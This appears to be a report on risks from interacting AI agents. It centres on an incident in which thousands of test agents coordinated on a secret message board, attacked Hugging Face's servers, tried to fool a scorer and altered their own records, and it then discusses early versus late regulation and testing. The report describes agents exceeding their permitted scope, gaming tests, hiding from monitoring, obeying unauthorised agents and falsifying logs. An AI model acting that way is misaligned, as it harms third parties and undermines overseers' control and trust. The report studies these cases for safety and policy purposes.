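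Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examines how the agents behaved. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with a longer technical report.

### A test with impossible tasks

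From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit software flaws. Each agent received a program with a particular flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Each was supposed to work alone. About 95% of the agents later involved in the incident ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

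Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw gave no way to reach the data. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one the models had solved before.

Late on 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task noticed that other agents were using the same internal service and left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

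This effort did not improve the agents' scores. They had worked out the hidden answers within hours, but after reading the paper on the test, they believed a scorer would also check how they had found the answers. They spent days looking for a way to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the check.

### How the agents divided the work

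The agent that started the board had a limited compute budget. About ten hours later, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and the first agent shared its notes. The second agent then delegated work by sending hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that took them often passed parts on to others. When Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to the second agent.

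So the group had an orchestrator that nobody had appointed, though it was never fully in charge. The attack on Hugging Face began as a side project, and other agents took over coordinating it once it started to succeed. Hundreds of agents then stopped what they were doing and each picked a "lane", or part of the attack.

The agents also developed rules as they went. An agent could veto a plan, claim ownership of a shared tool or ask the others to hold off. One created a personal mailbox, which nobody used. Five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently, and this time it spread. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages.

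Some agents gave up their own chances for the group. Certain experiments risked ending the run of whichever agent tried them, so only the others could learn from the result. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent with a very large budget hesitated but agreed after others urged it on. It reasoned that its own task was probably lost anyway.

These experiments are the best evidence that the group could do things a single agent could not, since a lone agent would have had no other agent to pass the result to. Wijk and colleagues think even very long-lived single agents would probably have missed several of the group's other achievements. But they ran no comparison, and they concede that some of the coordination may have been a distraction. The group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period they studied.

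### Why agents joined, and what they knew

Wijk and colleagues used AI to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Most gave several. Of the 100 agents, 97 cited getting information about the scorer, and 89 cited getting solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 cited an assignment or the division of labour, and 21 cited helping other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely.

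Agents shared discoveries freely, even when this didn't help with their own tasks. Eric Wallace, an OpenAI researcher, said at a security conference that agents with different tasks reasoned that helping the group could save everyone time, according to SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026).

The agents generally knew they were violating their instructions, which allowed them to use only the specified flaw. In the sample of 10 to 30 transcripts the investigators checked for this, agents often acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, and none concluded that it was an intended part of the task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

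A few agents set limits on what they would do. One refused to take part, and another kept using stolen access but avoided deleting or restarting anything. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, even though the group was breaking into a company's servers, and the third agent obeyed. OpenAI found other agents that withdrew, and some that took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

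But refusals were rare. Of the 533 agents already on the board before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, though some only briefly. None is known to have alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it and did not look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

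### Where coordination broke down

The rules often worked. When the owner of a shared file stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and replaced the file. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. But another agent proposed something riskier, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did.

Agents also overwrote each other's work despite requests to hold off. One agent complained that another was blocking a shared queue with its programs and ignoring requests to pause, much like the agents in Anthropic's queue experiment. Another agent thought it had found a pattern in system resets and told a whole team to prepare for the next one, which did not come when it predicted.

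The most worrying failures involved authority. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent, which had no right to authorise anything, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent dropped its objection and wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" Signatures would not have solved this, because they prove only who sent an order.

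The attack continued despite the agents' poor coordination. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators the investigators had identified. The investigators suspect an outside process stopped them, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Agents went on to break into parts of OpenAI's own research systems, which triggered the alert that led to their discovery on 19 July.

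### How reliable is the investigation?

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth and received the message board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of computing.

The investigators learned much more when they had more time. By the second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which turned out to contain only around 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set. To test it, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 to an agent in the new set. They did not learn until the third visit that agents had altered some of their own records.

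At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained such alterations. The ones found were all small, obvious tests, but a more skilful forgery would be harder to spot. The investigators also could not question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away.

The investigators could not read so much text in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. It made mistakes that they sometimes took a while to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. It was also one of the two models that had taken part in the incident, and the investigators cannot rule out that it misled them. The basic counts and quoted messages are therefore more trustworthy than the percentages for motives.

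OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove confidential information. Nearly all the evidence covered 7 to 13 July, so it left out the earlier training and the later break-in at OpenAI. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or check its report. They admit that worries about discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting choices, but they stand by their conclusions.

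### Two other cases

Anderson compares the attack with two other incidents. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project by pressuring its maintainer. Copies of the model in separate test runs also coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created.

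Anderson considers this less serious than the OpenAI case, but a different company had trained the model, so unplanned coordination was not unique to one OpenAI prototype. Both cases arose in cybersecurity tests, where agents have the skills and encouragement to break into systems, so they are a poor guide to how often agents doing office work would behave this way.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. People planned the division of labour, having Claude split the campaign into harmless-looking tasks that other Claude agents then carried out. Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect the campaign from the separate tasks.

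### Would ordinary precautions have been enough?

SIPRI's researchers had worried that agents might together learn to get around their safeguards. Less than a year later, hundreds of agents did so without anyone planning it, and they probably achieved things none could have done alone. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack.

The incident does not support SIPRI's stronger claim, that danger remains even if every agent does what its user wants, because these agents were breaking their instructions and often acknowledged it. In the espionage case, the agents did what their user wanted, but the user was a criminal. None of the three incidents involved well-behaved agents harming well-meaning users, the way they do in the overloaded server example. None provides evidence about how agents from competing developers affect each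 other.

Much of what happened at OpenAI also looks avoidable. Almost all the tasks discussed on the board were ones that no model had solved, so letting agents report a task as broken might have removed much of the motive. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous cyber work. Its system for monitoring models' reasoning did not cover these tests.

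OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved the monitor using what it had learned from the incident, so the estimate doesn't show that the version available in July would have worked. OpenAI also found that its standard product software and instructions could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test.

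People also had several chances to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents using such a board in an ExploitGym test, but on-call responders advised that the test could continue. Agents caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, which happened to wipe the board. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

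Ordinary precautions would therefore probably have prevented this attack. But in June, OpenAI's staff had evidence that supposedly isolated agents were communicating, and they did not treat it as a reason to stop. SIPRI's concern with interaction would have helped, because it makes such contact a warning sign even before serious damage occurs. Hugging Face had no control over OpenAI's precautions and had to deal with agents it did not know.

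### Did training teach the agents to defer?

OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to subagents and communicate with them through an official tool. It believes the models carried this habit into settings without the tool. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were meant to keep separate, rose sharply. According to Anderson, OpenAI also thinks subagent training was an important reason agents deferred to each other.

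This is plausible, since a good subagent accepts assignments from another agent without much argument, and the agent that obeyed "GO" did just that. But a trend within one training run is weak evidence of the cause. A better test would be to train the same model with and without the subagent tasks and compare the results.

Another, more direct explanation is that the research model may have learned in training that following advice from unknown agents is rewarded. It was in training while an earlier message board existed, and OpenAI found that training sometimes rewarded unauthorised collaboration. Both explanations could be true, but they call for different fixes. Changing how subagents learn to take orders would not help much if other training kept rewarding secret cooperation.

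Deference also seems to explain only part of the attack. Most of the 100 agents in the motive analysis expected to find something useful for themselves, and only a quarter cited an assignment or the division of labour. Anderson suggests finding out whether Anthropic uses similar subagent training, since Anthropic's agents also coordinated without permission. He would be less worried if such training explained most of the behaviour than if models had learned to behave this way as a generally useful strategy.

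### Anderson's four lessons

The espionage campaign is good evidence for Anderson's view that a group may be unsafe even when its members look safe. The OpenAI case fits less well, since many of those agents were already misbehaving.

Over 90% of the established board members quickly joined the attack, which supports Anderson's warning that copies of a model can go wrong together. However, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of the total. The correlation was strong among agents that had reached the board, often with the same kind of impossible task, but not across all copies.

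Anderson's most speculative lesson is that rogue groups will tend to have ambitious goals. Agents with ambitious goals get stuck more often and need more help, so they have more reason to form groups and recruit others. If people shut down some groups, the most persistent and secretive may survive. The OpenAI agents did seek help when stuck, and 66 of the 100 joiners wanted shared tools or login details, but their aim was to pass a test. The board came back after OpenAI wiped it, but new agents built the second one, so this is also weak evidence of survival. Anderson calls the evidence mixed.

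Finally, Anderson argues that training against one kind of failure can cause another. Agents that cooperate readily may collude, while agents that resist outside influence may fight or become harder to correct. Some direct evidence supports this. After Anthropic trained Claude to do business tasks and resist hostile agents, the model lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in a simulated business competition. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8.

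OpenAI now plans to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which could make them too distrustful. Mythos 5's results in Anthropic's trust experiments suggest that a model can avoid this. But Mythos 5 was also the model that coordinated across the UK institute's test runs, so a model that judges well whom to believe may still judge poorly when to cooperate.

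## Is it better to act early or to wait?

None of the scenarios that SIPRI's researchers described in 2025 looked much like the attack on Hugging Face less than a year later. A government that had written detailed rules in 2025 would probably have aimed them at something else. Supporters of early safeguards can point out how quickly the attack came, while those who prefer to wait can answer that almost nobody foresaw its form.

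### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

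Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, manufacturers could easily have changed their designs, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time people could see these effects, too many other things depended on the car for manufacturers to change it easily.

Collingridge advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, because he did not think better forecasting would solve this problem. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can undo it at low cost. He was wary of projects with long lead times, large units, heavy investment and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power stations and the US space shuttle. When nobody knew what a correction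 would cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because a wrong choice would lose less money.

Suppose a hospital gives its appointment bookings to a group of agents. It could close the booking desk on the same day, or keep a few clerks for a year and compare the agents' bookings with theirs. If the agents start double-booking surgeons, a hospital that kept its clerks notices within days and goes back to them, but one that closed the desk has to hire and train people while patients wait.

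But the hospital has to pay the clerks, and Croy's main objection is about this expense. The hospital can't decide how many clerks to keep, or for how long, without some idea of how likely the agents are to fail and how badly. Croy argues that Collingridge's recommendation therefore requires the kind of prediction Collingridge had given up on. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution either.

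Croy would moderate the remedy rather than reject it. The effects of some technologies are easier to predict than others, and people in 1990 could forecast the effects of an electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of a car. When people know little, they should develop several options and make sure some are easy to correct.

AI agents seem closer to the electric car. Overloaded servers, impersonation and price-fixing are old problems with well-understood causes, even if the agents causing them are new. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, makes a similar point about pollution. Many of the technologies that regulators have controlled successfully were new, but their risks came from familiar materials and chemistry. Regulators often acted late, for example after millions of dirty cars were already on the road, but they eventually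 brought the pollution under control.

In civil aviation and nuclear power, where the risks are complex and accidents are too rare for people to learn much from them, engineers built several layers of protection into the equipment, procedures and training. This was easier because a fairly small number of competent organisations ran the systems. Conditions are similar when an AI company runs an orchestrator and its subagents, but not on the open internet.

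The article's list of harder cases is less encouraging, because agents partly fit three of the cases: risks with newly discovered causes, risks that depend heavily on how people respond to a technology, and technologies whose abilities are broad and poorly defined. The article also warns that catching up late counts as success only if the damage isn't sudden or irreversible. That condition would hold for a booking backlog but not for a leak of the hospital's patient records.

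### How a design gets locked in

Collingridge's claim that change becomes costly has a counterpart in economics. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers can use either side of the road. At first they split more or less at random. If one side gets far enough ahead, perhaps because a dog ran into the road at the right moment, everyone else joins it. After that, a small reward would not persuade anyone to switch sides.

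Network effects can lock users into a technology because each user gains from choosing what the others have chosen. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows that a whole economy can get stuck this way with an inferior technology, which ordinary taxes or subsidies may not dislodge.

Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces an example from Arthur in which two designs compete. The table gives the payoff to a new adopter, which depends on how many people have already adopted the same design.

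| Earlier adopters of the same design | 0 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from design A | 10 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Payoff from design B | 4 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 31 |

Design A could be a message format for agents with no identity checks, and design B a format that has them. B is inconvenient while few agents can prove who they are, but it is worth more than A once most of them can. The first adopter would get a value of 10 from A and 4 from B, so they pick A, which makes A even more attractive to the next adopter. After 90 people have chosen A, a newcomer gets 19 from A and still only 4 from B, although B would have been worth 31 if those 90 people had chosen it instead.

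Suppose a government pays people just enough to choose B. If it starts right away, it has to pay about 20 adopters a total of 63, after which B attracts users without help. If it waits until 90 people have adopted A, it has to pay 50 newcomers a total of about 380. The delay makes the subsidy six times as expensive, and the first 90 people are still using A. Arthur made up the payoffs, so the ratio isn't an estimate for any real protocol, but the example shows how adding a safeguard later can cost much more than adding it earlier.

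Another economist, Paul David, listed three conditions for lock-in. The parts of a system have to fit together, a shared design has to become more valuable as more people use it, and investments have to be hard to reverse. Railways meet all three. George Stephenson copied his track width from coal tramways near Newcastle, and more than half of the world's railway routes still use it, though engineers have usually preferred a wider track.

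Agent protocols clearly meet the first two of David's conditions but only partly meet the third. A company can update software overnight and write a program that translates between two formats, which a railway can't do with its track.

Some economists think the danger of lock-in is exaggerated. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that people who can see that B is better have good reason to help it succeed. B's owner, for example, could sell it below cost until it catches on and raise the price later. They also questioned a famous example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard. In the studies they cited, the supposedly superior Dvorak keyboard had an advantage of no more than 2% to 6%.

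This argument is good for keyboards, where the buyer gets most of the benefit, but weaker for safeguards. An identity check that stops a thief's agent from defrauding strangers protects people who may never have paid the company that built the check, so the company has less to gain from promoting it. The argument also requires someone to know early on which design is better, and Puffert points out that people choosing between new technologies often don't.

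### Three internet retrofits

The internet is a good test of SIPRI's claim that retrofitting is often "costly and cumbersome", because its early designers left out several protections that people later had to add.

Email authentication took decades to develop and spread. The standard for sending email dates from 1982, when the network connected a few hundred computers and most users had little reason to lie about who they were. Anyone could write any address in the "from" line. Engineers later published three fixes: SPF in 2006, which lets a domain list the servers allowed to send its mail; DKIM in 2007, which adds a digital signature; and DMARC in 2012, which tells the receiving server what to do with mail that fails the checks. Adoption stayed patchy because senders who used them saw little benefit while receivers still accepted unauthenticated mail. In February 2024, 42 years after the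 original standard, Google and Yahoo began to require all three from anyone sending them mail in bulk. Google later reported a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users.

**Secure routing** has taken even longer relative to its importance. Networks use a protocol from 1989 to announce which addresses they can reach, and for years they accepted each other's announcements without checking them. In February 2008, Pakistan's state telecom company tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally drew in YouTube traffic from around the world, taking the site offline for about two hours. Since 2011, address holders have been able to publish a signed record of which network may announce their addresses, but these records didn't cover half of the routes in the older and still widely used IPv4 system until 2024. The records also have no effect unless other networks check them, which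 many large carriers began to do only around 2019 and 2020. The check confirms where a route ends, but not the path the traffic takes to get there.

**Web encryption** went much better in the end. Netscape added it to its browser in 1995, a few years after the web became public, but for two decades most sites used it only for passwords and payments, if at all. The share of pages loaded by Firefox users that were encrypted then rose from about 40% at the end of 2015 to about 81% by early 2020.

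In December 2015, Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit, began issuing free certificates automatically, which removed most of the expense and effort of encrypting a site. In July 2018, Google's Chrome browser began labeling every unencrypted site "not secure". Just as importantly, a site that switches to encryption protects its own visitors immediately, even if no other site switches.

Adding safeguards later can work, and quite quickly, if they benefit whoever adopts them or if a few gatekeepers insist on them. Email improved quickly once two large providers acted together. Networks of agents also have possible gatekeepers, since a few companies make the leading models and one foundation hosts the two main protocols. But anyone can run an open model on their own computer and ignore both the companies and the foundation. Identifying agents also resembles secure routing more than web encryption, because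 proving an agent's identity achieves little if nobody checks it.

These histories show delay more clearly than cost. Nobody can know how email would have developed if messages had been signed from 1982, and signatures might have been so troublesome on the computers of the time that people chose a different system. The histories do suggest that some retrofits are "costly and cumbersome" and others are not, and that the difference depends more on who benefits than on how old the technology is.

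### The case for waiting

The fullest case against heavy early regulation comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and people to stay in control of it. They restated their policy views in a second essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Neither essay is mainly about agents dealing with other agents, but most of the reasoning applies to that case too.

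**Nobody knows enough to write the right rules.** *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, cites as a warning a 1992 US law on home taping that the personal computer made largely obsolete almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that rules also freeze categories too early. For example, a law might call all insurance work "high-risk", whether the task is deciding a claim or reading a scanned form. A law on "multi-agent systems" could make the same mistake by treating an orchestrator that compares hotels like two rival trading agents.

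A wrong rule can also do lasting harm. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it. To comply, software makers shipped versions with deliberately weak keys abroad. Kapoor and Narayanan note that court rulings and executive action later rolled back the restrictions, and that encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But in 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys, and that attackers could force browsers to use them.

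The best reply to the case for waiting is that people already understand some failures well enough to act on them. Nobody needs to foresee every use of agents to know that a shared queue needs a limit. Narayanan and Kapoor also give examples of early rules that helped a technology spread. A US law of 2000 made electronic signatures legally valid. In 2016 the US aviation regulator set clear rules for small drones, after which the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly. The signature law made the legal position clear and left people largely free to choose the technology, which may be why it aged better than the law on home taping.

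**Compliance costs favour large companies.** Suppose a law makes every developer test its agents against its competitors' agents, which costs each developer $1 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion and 20% for a start-up with sales of $5 million. If the start-up closes, more people use the same few models, which makes correlated failures more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly compare the result of limiting who may build powerful AI to the early 2000s, when worms spread easily because so many computers ran Windows.

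This is plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue it from principle and give no measurements. A law could also exempt small developers or provide a shared place to test. Waiting favours large companies too. If nobody agrees on an open way to identify agents, the biggest platform may impose its own, and network effects could then keep competitors out for years.

**Existing law already applies.** The law on fraud still covers fraud committed by an agent. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers work within a "complex tapestry" of rules, including contract, liability and criminal law. Shamir (2024), in *AI Agents*, reports another version of the argument, that rules for language models will presumably cover agents too because agents run on those models.

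Other critics think regulators are focusing on the wrong thing. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) compares AI with electricity and aviation, which are also risky, and says the harder question is where the risk arises. The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) argues that governments should regulate particular uses rather than the models themselves. It also supports judging AI by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what society already accepts from older technology.

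That is a fair test, and only some interaction risks pass it. Several hundred agents recruiting each other to attack a company would be a new kind of problem, unlike a single bot flooding a server. Existing law also has trouble when nobody can tell whose agent did the damage. Hugging Face would have had nobody to sue if OpenAI had not come forward. AI Frontiers lists other open questions, such as whether an agent's promise binds its user and how to divide liability among users, developers and intermediaries. Courts can settle many of these questions over time, but a way to trace agents would help.

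**Restraint lets rivals get ahead.** Shamir also reports the objection that early limits would stifle innovation and that reckless states would carry on regardless. This has some force against a ban or a long approval process, but much less against incident reports or a log of which agent sent which message, because these hardly slow anyone down.

**If people can't foresee which failure will come, they may do better to prepare for failures in general.** Narayanan and Kapoor define resilience, roughly, as acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. The internet survived its early worms because companies built better browsers, patched faster and paid people to report flaws, not because governments limited access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this process was painful. Teenagers brought down major shopping sites, and government action on security might well have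 reduced the harm.

This is probably the strongest objection, but it doesn't really support waiting. Early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers are all on Narayanan and Kapoor's own list, and they take time to set up. In 2026 they wrote that resilience needs investment and planning, and that governments have neglected it. They oppose precaution that restricts what people may build or release.

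One part of their case looks weaker since July 2026. They argued that a badly behaved system would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage during testing, before any customer could have noticed a problem and stopped using them. Gradual adoption protects people only if the systems stay contained.

### A calculation with invented numbers

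Suppose safeguards cost 10 if people build them now. If they wait, the damage and late repairs cost 100 if the risk is real and nothing if it isn't. Assuming early safeguards would prevent that loss, building them now has the lower expected cost if there is more than a 10% chance that the risk is real.

Let *p* be the probability that the risk is real. Waiting leads to an average loss of 100*p*. If early safeguards always work, acting early leads to a loss of 10, so it is the better choice when *p* is above 10%.

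Early safeguards may not fit the failure that occurs. If they fit only half the time, the expected loss from acting early is 10 for the safeguards plus half of the expected damage, or 10 + 50*p*. That is less than the expected loss from waiting, 100*p*, when the probability of failure, *p*, is above 20%.

A misfit can also do harm of its own, as the weak encryption keys did. Suppose each misfit costs another 20, whether or not the risk is real. With a 50% chance of a misfit, that adds 10 on average, so acting costs 20 + 50*p* and is the better choice only when *p* is above 40%. In general, if safeguards cost *C*, fit with probability *f* and cost *M* when they don't fit, and the damage is *L*, people should act when

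*p* > (*C* + (1 − *f*) × *M*) / (*f* × *L*).

Doubts about the fit raise the threshold for acting from 10% to 40%, even though the danger is the same. Someone who thinks the risk has a 30% chance of being real should act in the first two cases and wait in the third. This may explain why people who agree about the risk disagree about regulation.

Collingridge's advice amounts to lowering *M*. If people can withdraw a misfit for 2 and not 20, the threshold falls from 40% to 22%.

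These figures are invented, and the calculation is simplified. It treats the choice as now or never, although people can act in stages. It includes only one risk, which is either real or not, when in practice there are many of different sizes. It leaves out who bears the losses. If a company would bear the 10 and the public most of the 100, the company may wait at probabilities where society would want it to act. It also leaves out what people lose if caution keeps a useful technology from them. Winter and Bullock suggest that overregulation of nuclear power led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths, because people kept breathing polluted air from other fuels.

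Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the calculation. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck. For AI risks, they see neither a good set of past cases nor a precise model, and forecasters' guesses often differ by a factor of ten or more. If one expert says 3% and another says 50%, a threshold of 20% can't settle whether to act early. This makes it hard to set policy by formula, though the formula is still useful for showing which assumption a disagreement depends on.

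### Measures that keep options open

The comparison changes if people can gather more information about a risk. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements could settle which. They think the most extreme AI risks are uncertain in a similar way, so research and observation can reduce the uncertainty. The same seems true of many interaction risks, since nobody yet knows how often the failures seen in experiments happen in ordinary use.

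Suppose monitoring costs 2, again an invented number. If the risk is real, monitoring has a 50% chance of revealing it in time for people to add the right safeguard, which costs 20 at that late stage. If monitoring doesn't reveal it in time, they suffer the full damage of 100. The average total cost is therefore 2 + 60*p*. The table compares this with waiting and with binding rules that fit half the time and cost 20 when they don't.

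| Probability that the risk is real | Wait | Monitor | Binding rules now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 5 | 22.5 |
| 20% | 20 | 14 | 30 |
| 40% | 40 | 26 | 40 |
| 60% | 60 | 38 | 50 |

Monitoring is at least as good as waiting if the risk is 5% or higher, and it is better than binding rules at any level of risk. So someone who puts the risk at 10% and someone who puts it at 60% could both support monitoring.

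But this result depends on people acting on what they learn. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to a secret message board but let the test continue. If a warning leads to the right safeguard only one time in ten, the expected loss from monitoring is 2 + 92*p*, and monitoring is the best option only when *p* is between 25% and about 43%. Above that range, binding rules are best despite their faults. Monitoring would therefore be a poor substitute for rules if nobody had the authority or staff to act on the reports.

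Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but to build the ability to regulate well by gathering information, hiring experts and passing flexible legal powers in advance. They stress that this takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will start too late. They would spend almost without limit on such preparation, since they think its cost falls on taxpayers and it barely affects innovation. The claim about innovation seems optimistic, because companies have to write reports, which takes time, and may have to reveal secrets, but this burden is surely smaller than needing a licence for every new agent.

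Regulators certainly have more information to gather. According to AI Frontiers, the AI Agent Index, a public database, covered 67 agents in early 2025. Fewer than 20% of their developers had disclosed a formal safety policy, and fewer than 10% had reported an external safety evaluation. These figures are old for a fast-moving field, and developers may test their agents without publishing the results. Still, a regulator at that time would have had very little published information on which to base good rules.

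Shamir wants visibility first for the same reason, and would leave detailed liability and design rules until later. An agent's ID could record which system it runs on, its past incidents and which agent created it, so that investigators could trace a chain of subagents back to a person. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz compare this to shipping, where vessels broadcast their identity, position and speed. They propose registries, unique IDs and a central place to report incidents. The comparison is helpful but makes tracking agents look easier than it is, since ships are large, expensive and hard to copy, while anyone can create and delete a thousand agents within hours.

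Binding design rules, however, can become locked in just as a technology can. A law might require every agent to use a particular message format, or to get human approval before each payment. If the format has a flaw, every agent will have it, and companies that have built products around the format will resist changing it. Winter and Bullock note that regulation tends to be harder to reverse than people expect.

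Some measures that look harmless are hard to reverse. An ID scheme for agents starts as a source of information, but once banks and shops refuse to deal with agents that lack an ID, it is as hard to replace as an email address. It could also become a tool for watching what people do through their agents. Before adopting such a scheme widely, governments and companies could try it in one industry, use an open format that allows new fields, and set a date on which it ends unless someone renews it. A cap on requests is easier to reverse, because an operator that sets it too low can raise it the same day.

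The case for binding rules is strongest where these less demanding measures would come too late. If the first failure could release a pathogen or expose millions of medical records, incident reports would mostly describe harm that could no longer be prevented. The laboratory in SIPRI's example doesn't need years of data to justify a physical lock that no agent can open. Such a rule is narrow, it works regardless of why an agent tries to open the door, and the laboratory can remove it later if it proves unnecessary.

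## How can interaction risks be tested while agents keep changing?

Whether to act early or wait depends on how likely a failure is, and testing is the obvious way to find out before anyone gets hurt. But leading developers release new models every few months, so companies may already be running the next generation by the time testers understand how the last one behaves in a group.

### Weak agents can look too dangerous or too safe

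Some failures fade as models improve. The GPT-3.5 drivers that blocked an ambulance might only have needed to predict each other better. A rule based on that result could address a problem that newer models no longer have.

Other failures need abilities that weak models lack. GPT-3.5 agents could hardly have kept a secret message board going for five days, let alone used it to attack Hugging Face, so testing them would have given no warning of that attack.

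A single test can both overstate and understate how safe agents are. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a government test in which some tasks hid a malicious instruction in a web page or a social media profile. Agents sometimes copied out the instruction as ordinary text instead of acting on it, which counted as resisting the attack. A more capable agent, or a more realistic attack, might have produced the opposite result. On some harmless tasks, the scorers failed any agent that could not get its tools to work, even if it had done nothing dangerous. Seah and colleagues concede that frequent technical failures made it hard to tell how safely the agents would behave once they became more competent.

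Testers can record separately whether an agent was able to do something and whether it chose to. The French participants tried a version of the scoring that included a specific question about failed tool calls. Testers can also run the same scenario on several generations of models. A failure that shrinks with each generation may need only a temporary safeguard, but one that grows deserves attention even while it is rare.

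### Too many combinations

With 20 models, there are 190 different pairs and 1,140 triples, and a 21st model would add 20 pairs and 190 triples. If each model can also have any of five sets of instructions and any of four sets of tools, the 20 models become 400 different agents, which form 79,800 pairs. There are too many larger groups to test them all. A group of ten agents can be filled from 20 models in about 20 million ways if several agents can run the same model.

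Testers also need to run every combination many times, because agents don't behave the same way each time. If a group fails in 1% of runs, testers need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Doing that for all 1,140 triples would take about 341,000 runs.

Testers can sample instead. Suppose 114 of the 1,140 triples, or 10%, are dangerous. A random sample of 30 then has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only one triple is dangerous, the chance falls to 2.6%, so sampling will probably miss rare problems.

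Another shortcut is to test every new model against the same small panel, perhaps four widely used agents and one that deliberately misbehaves. That takes five pairings per new model instead of the 20 needed to test it against every agent. The panel would need to change from time to time, because otherwise developers could tune their agents to work well only with those five.

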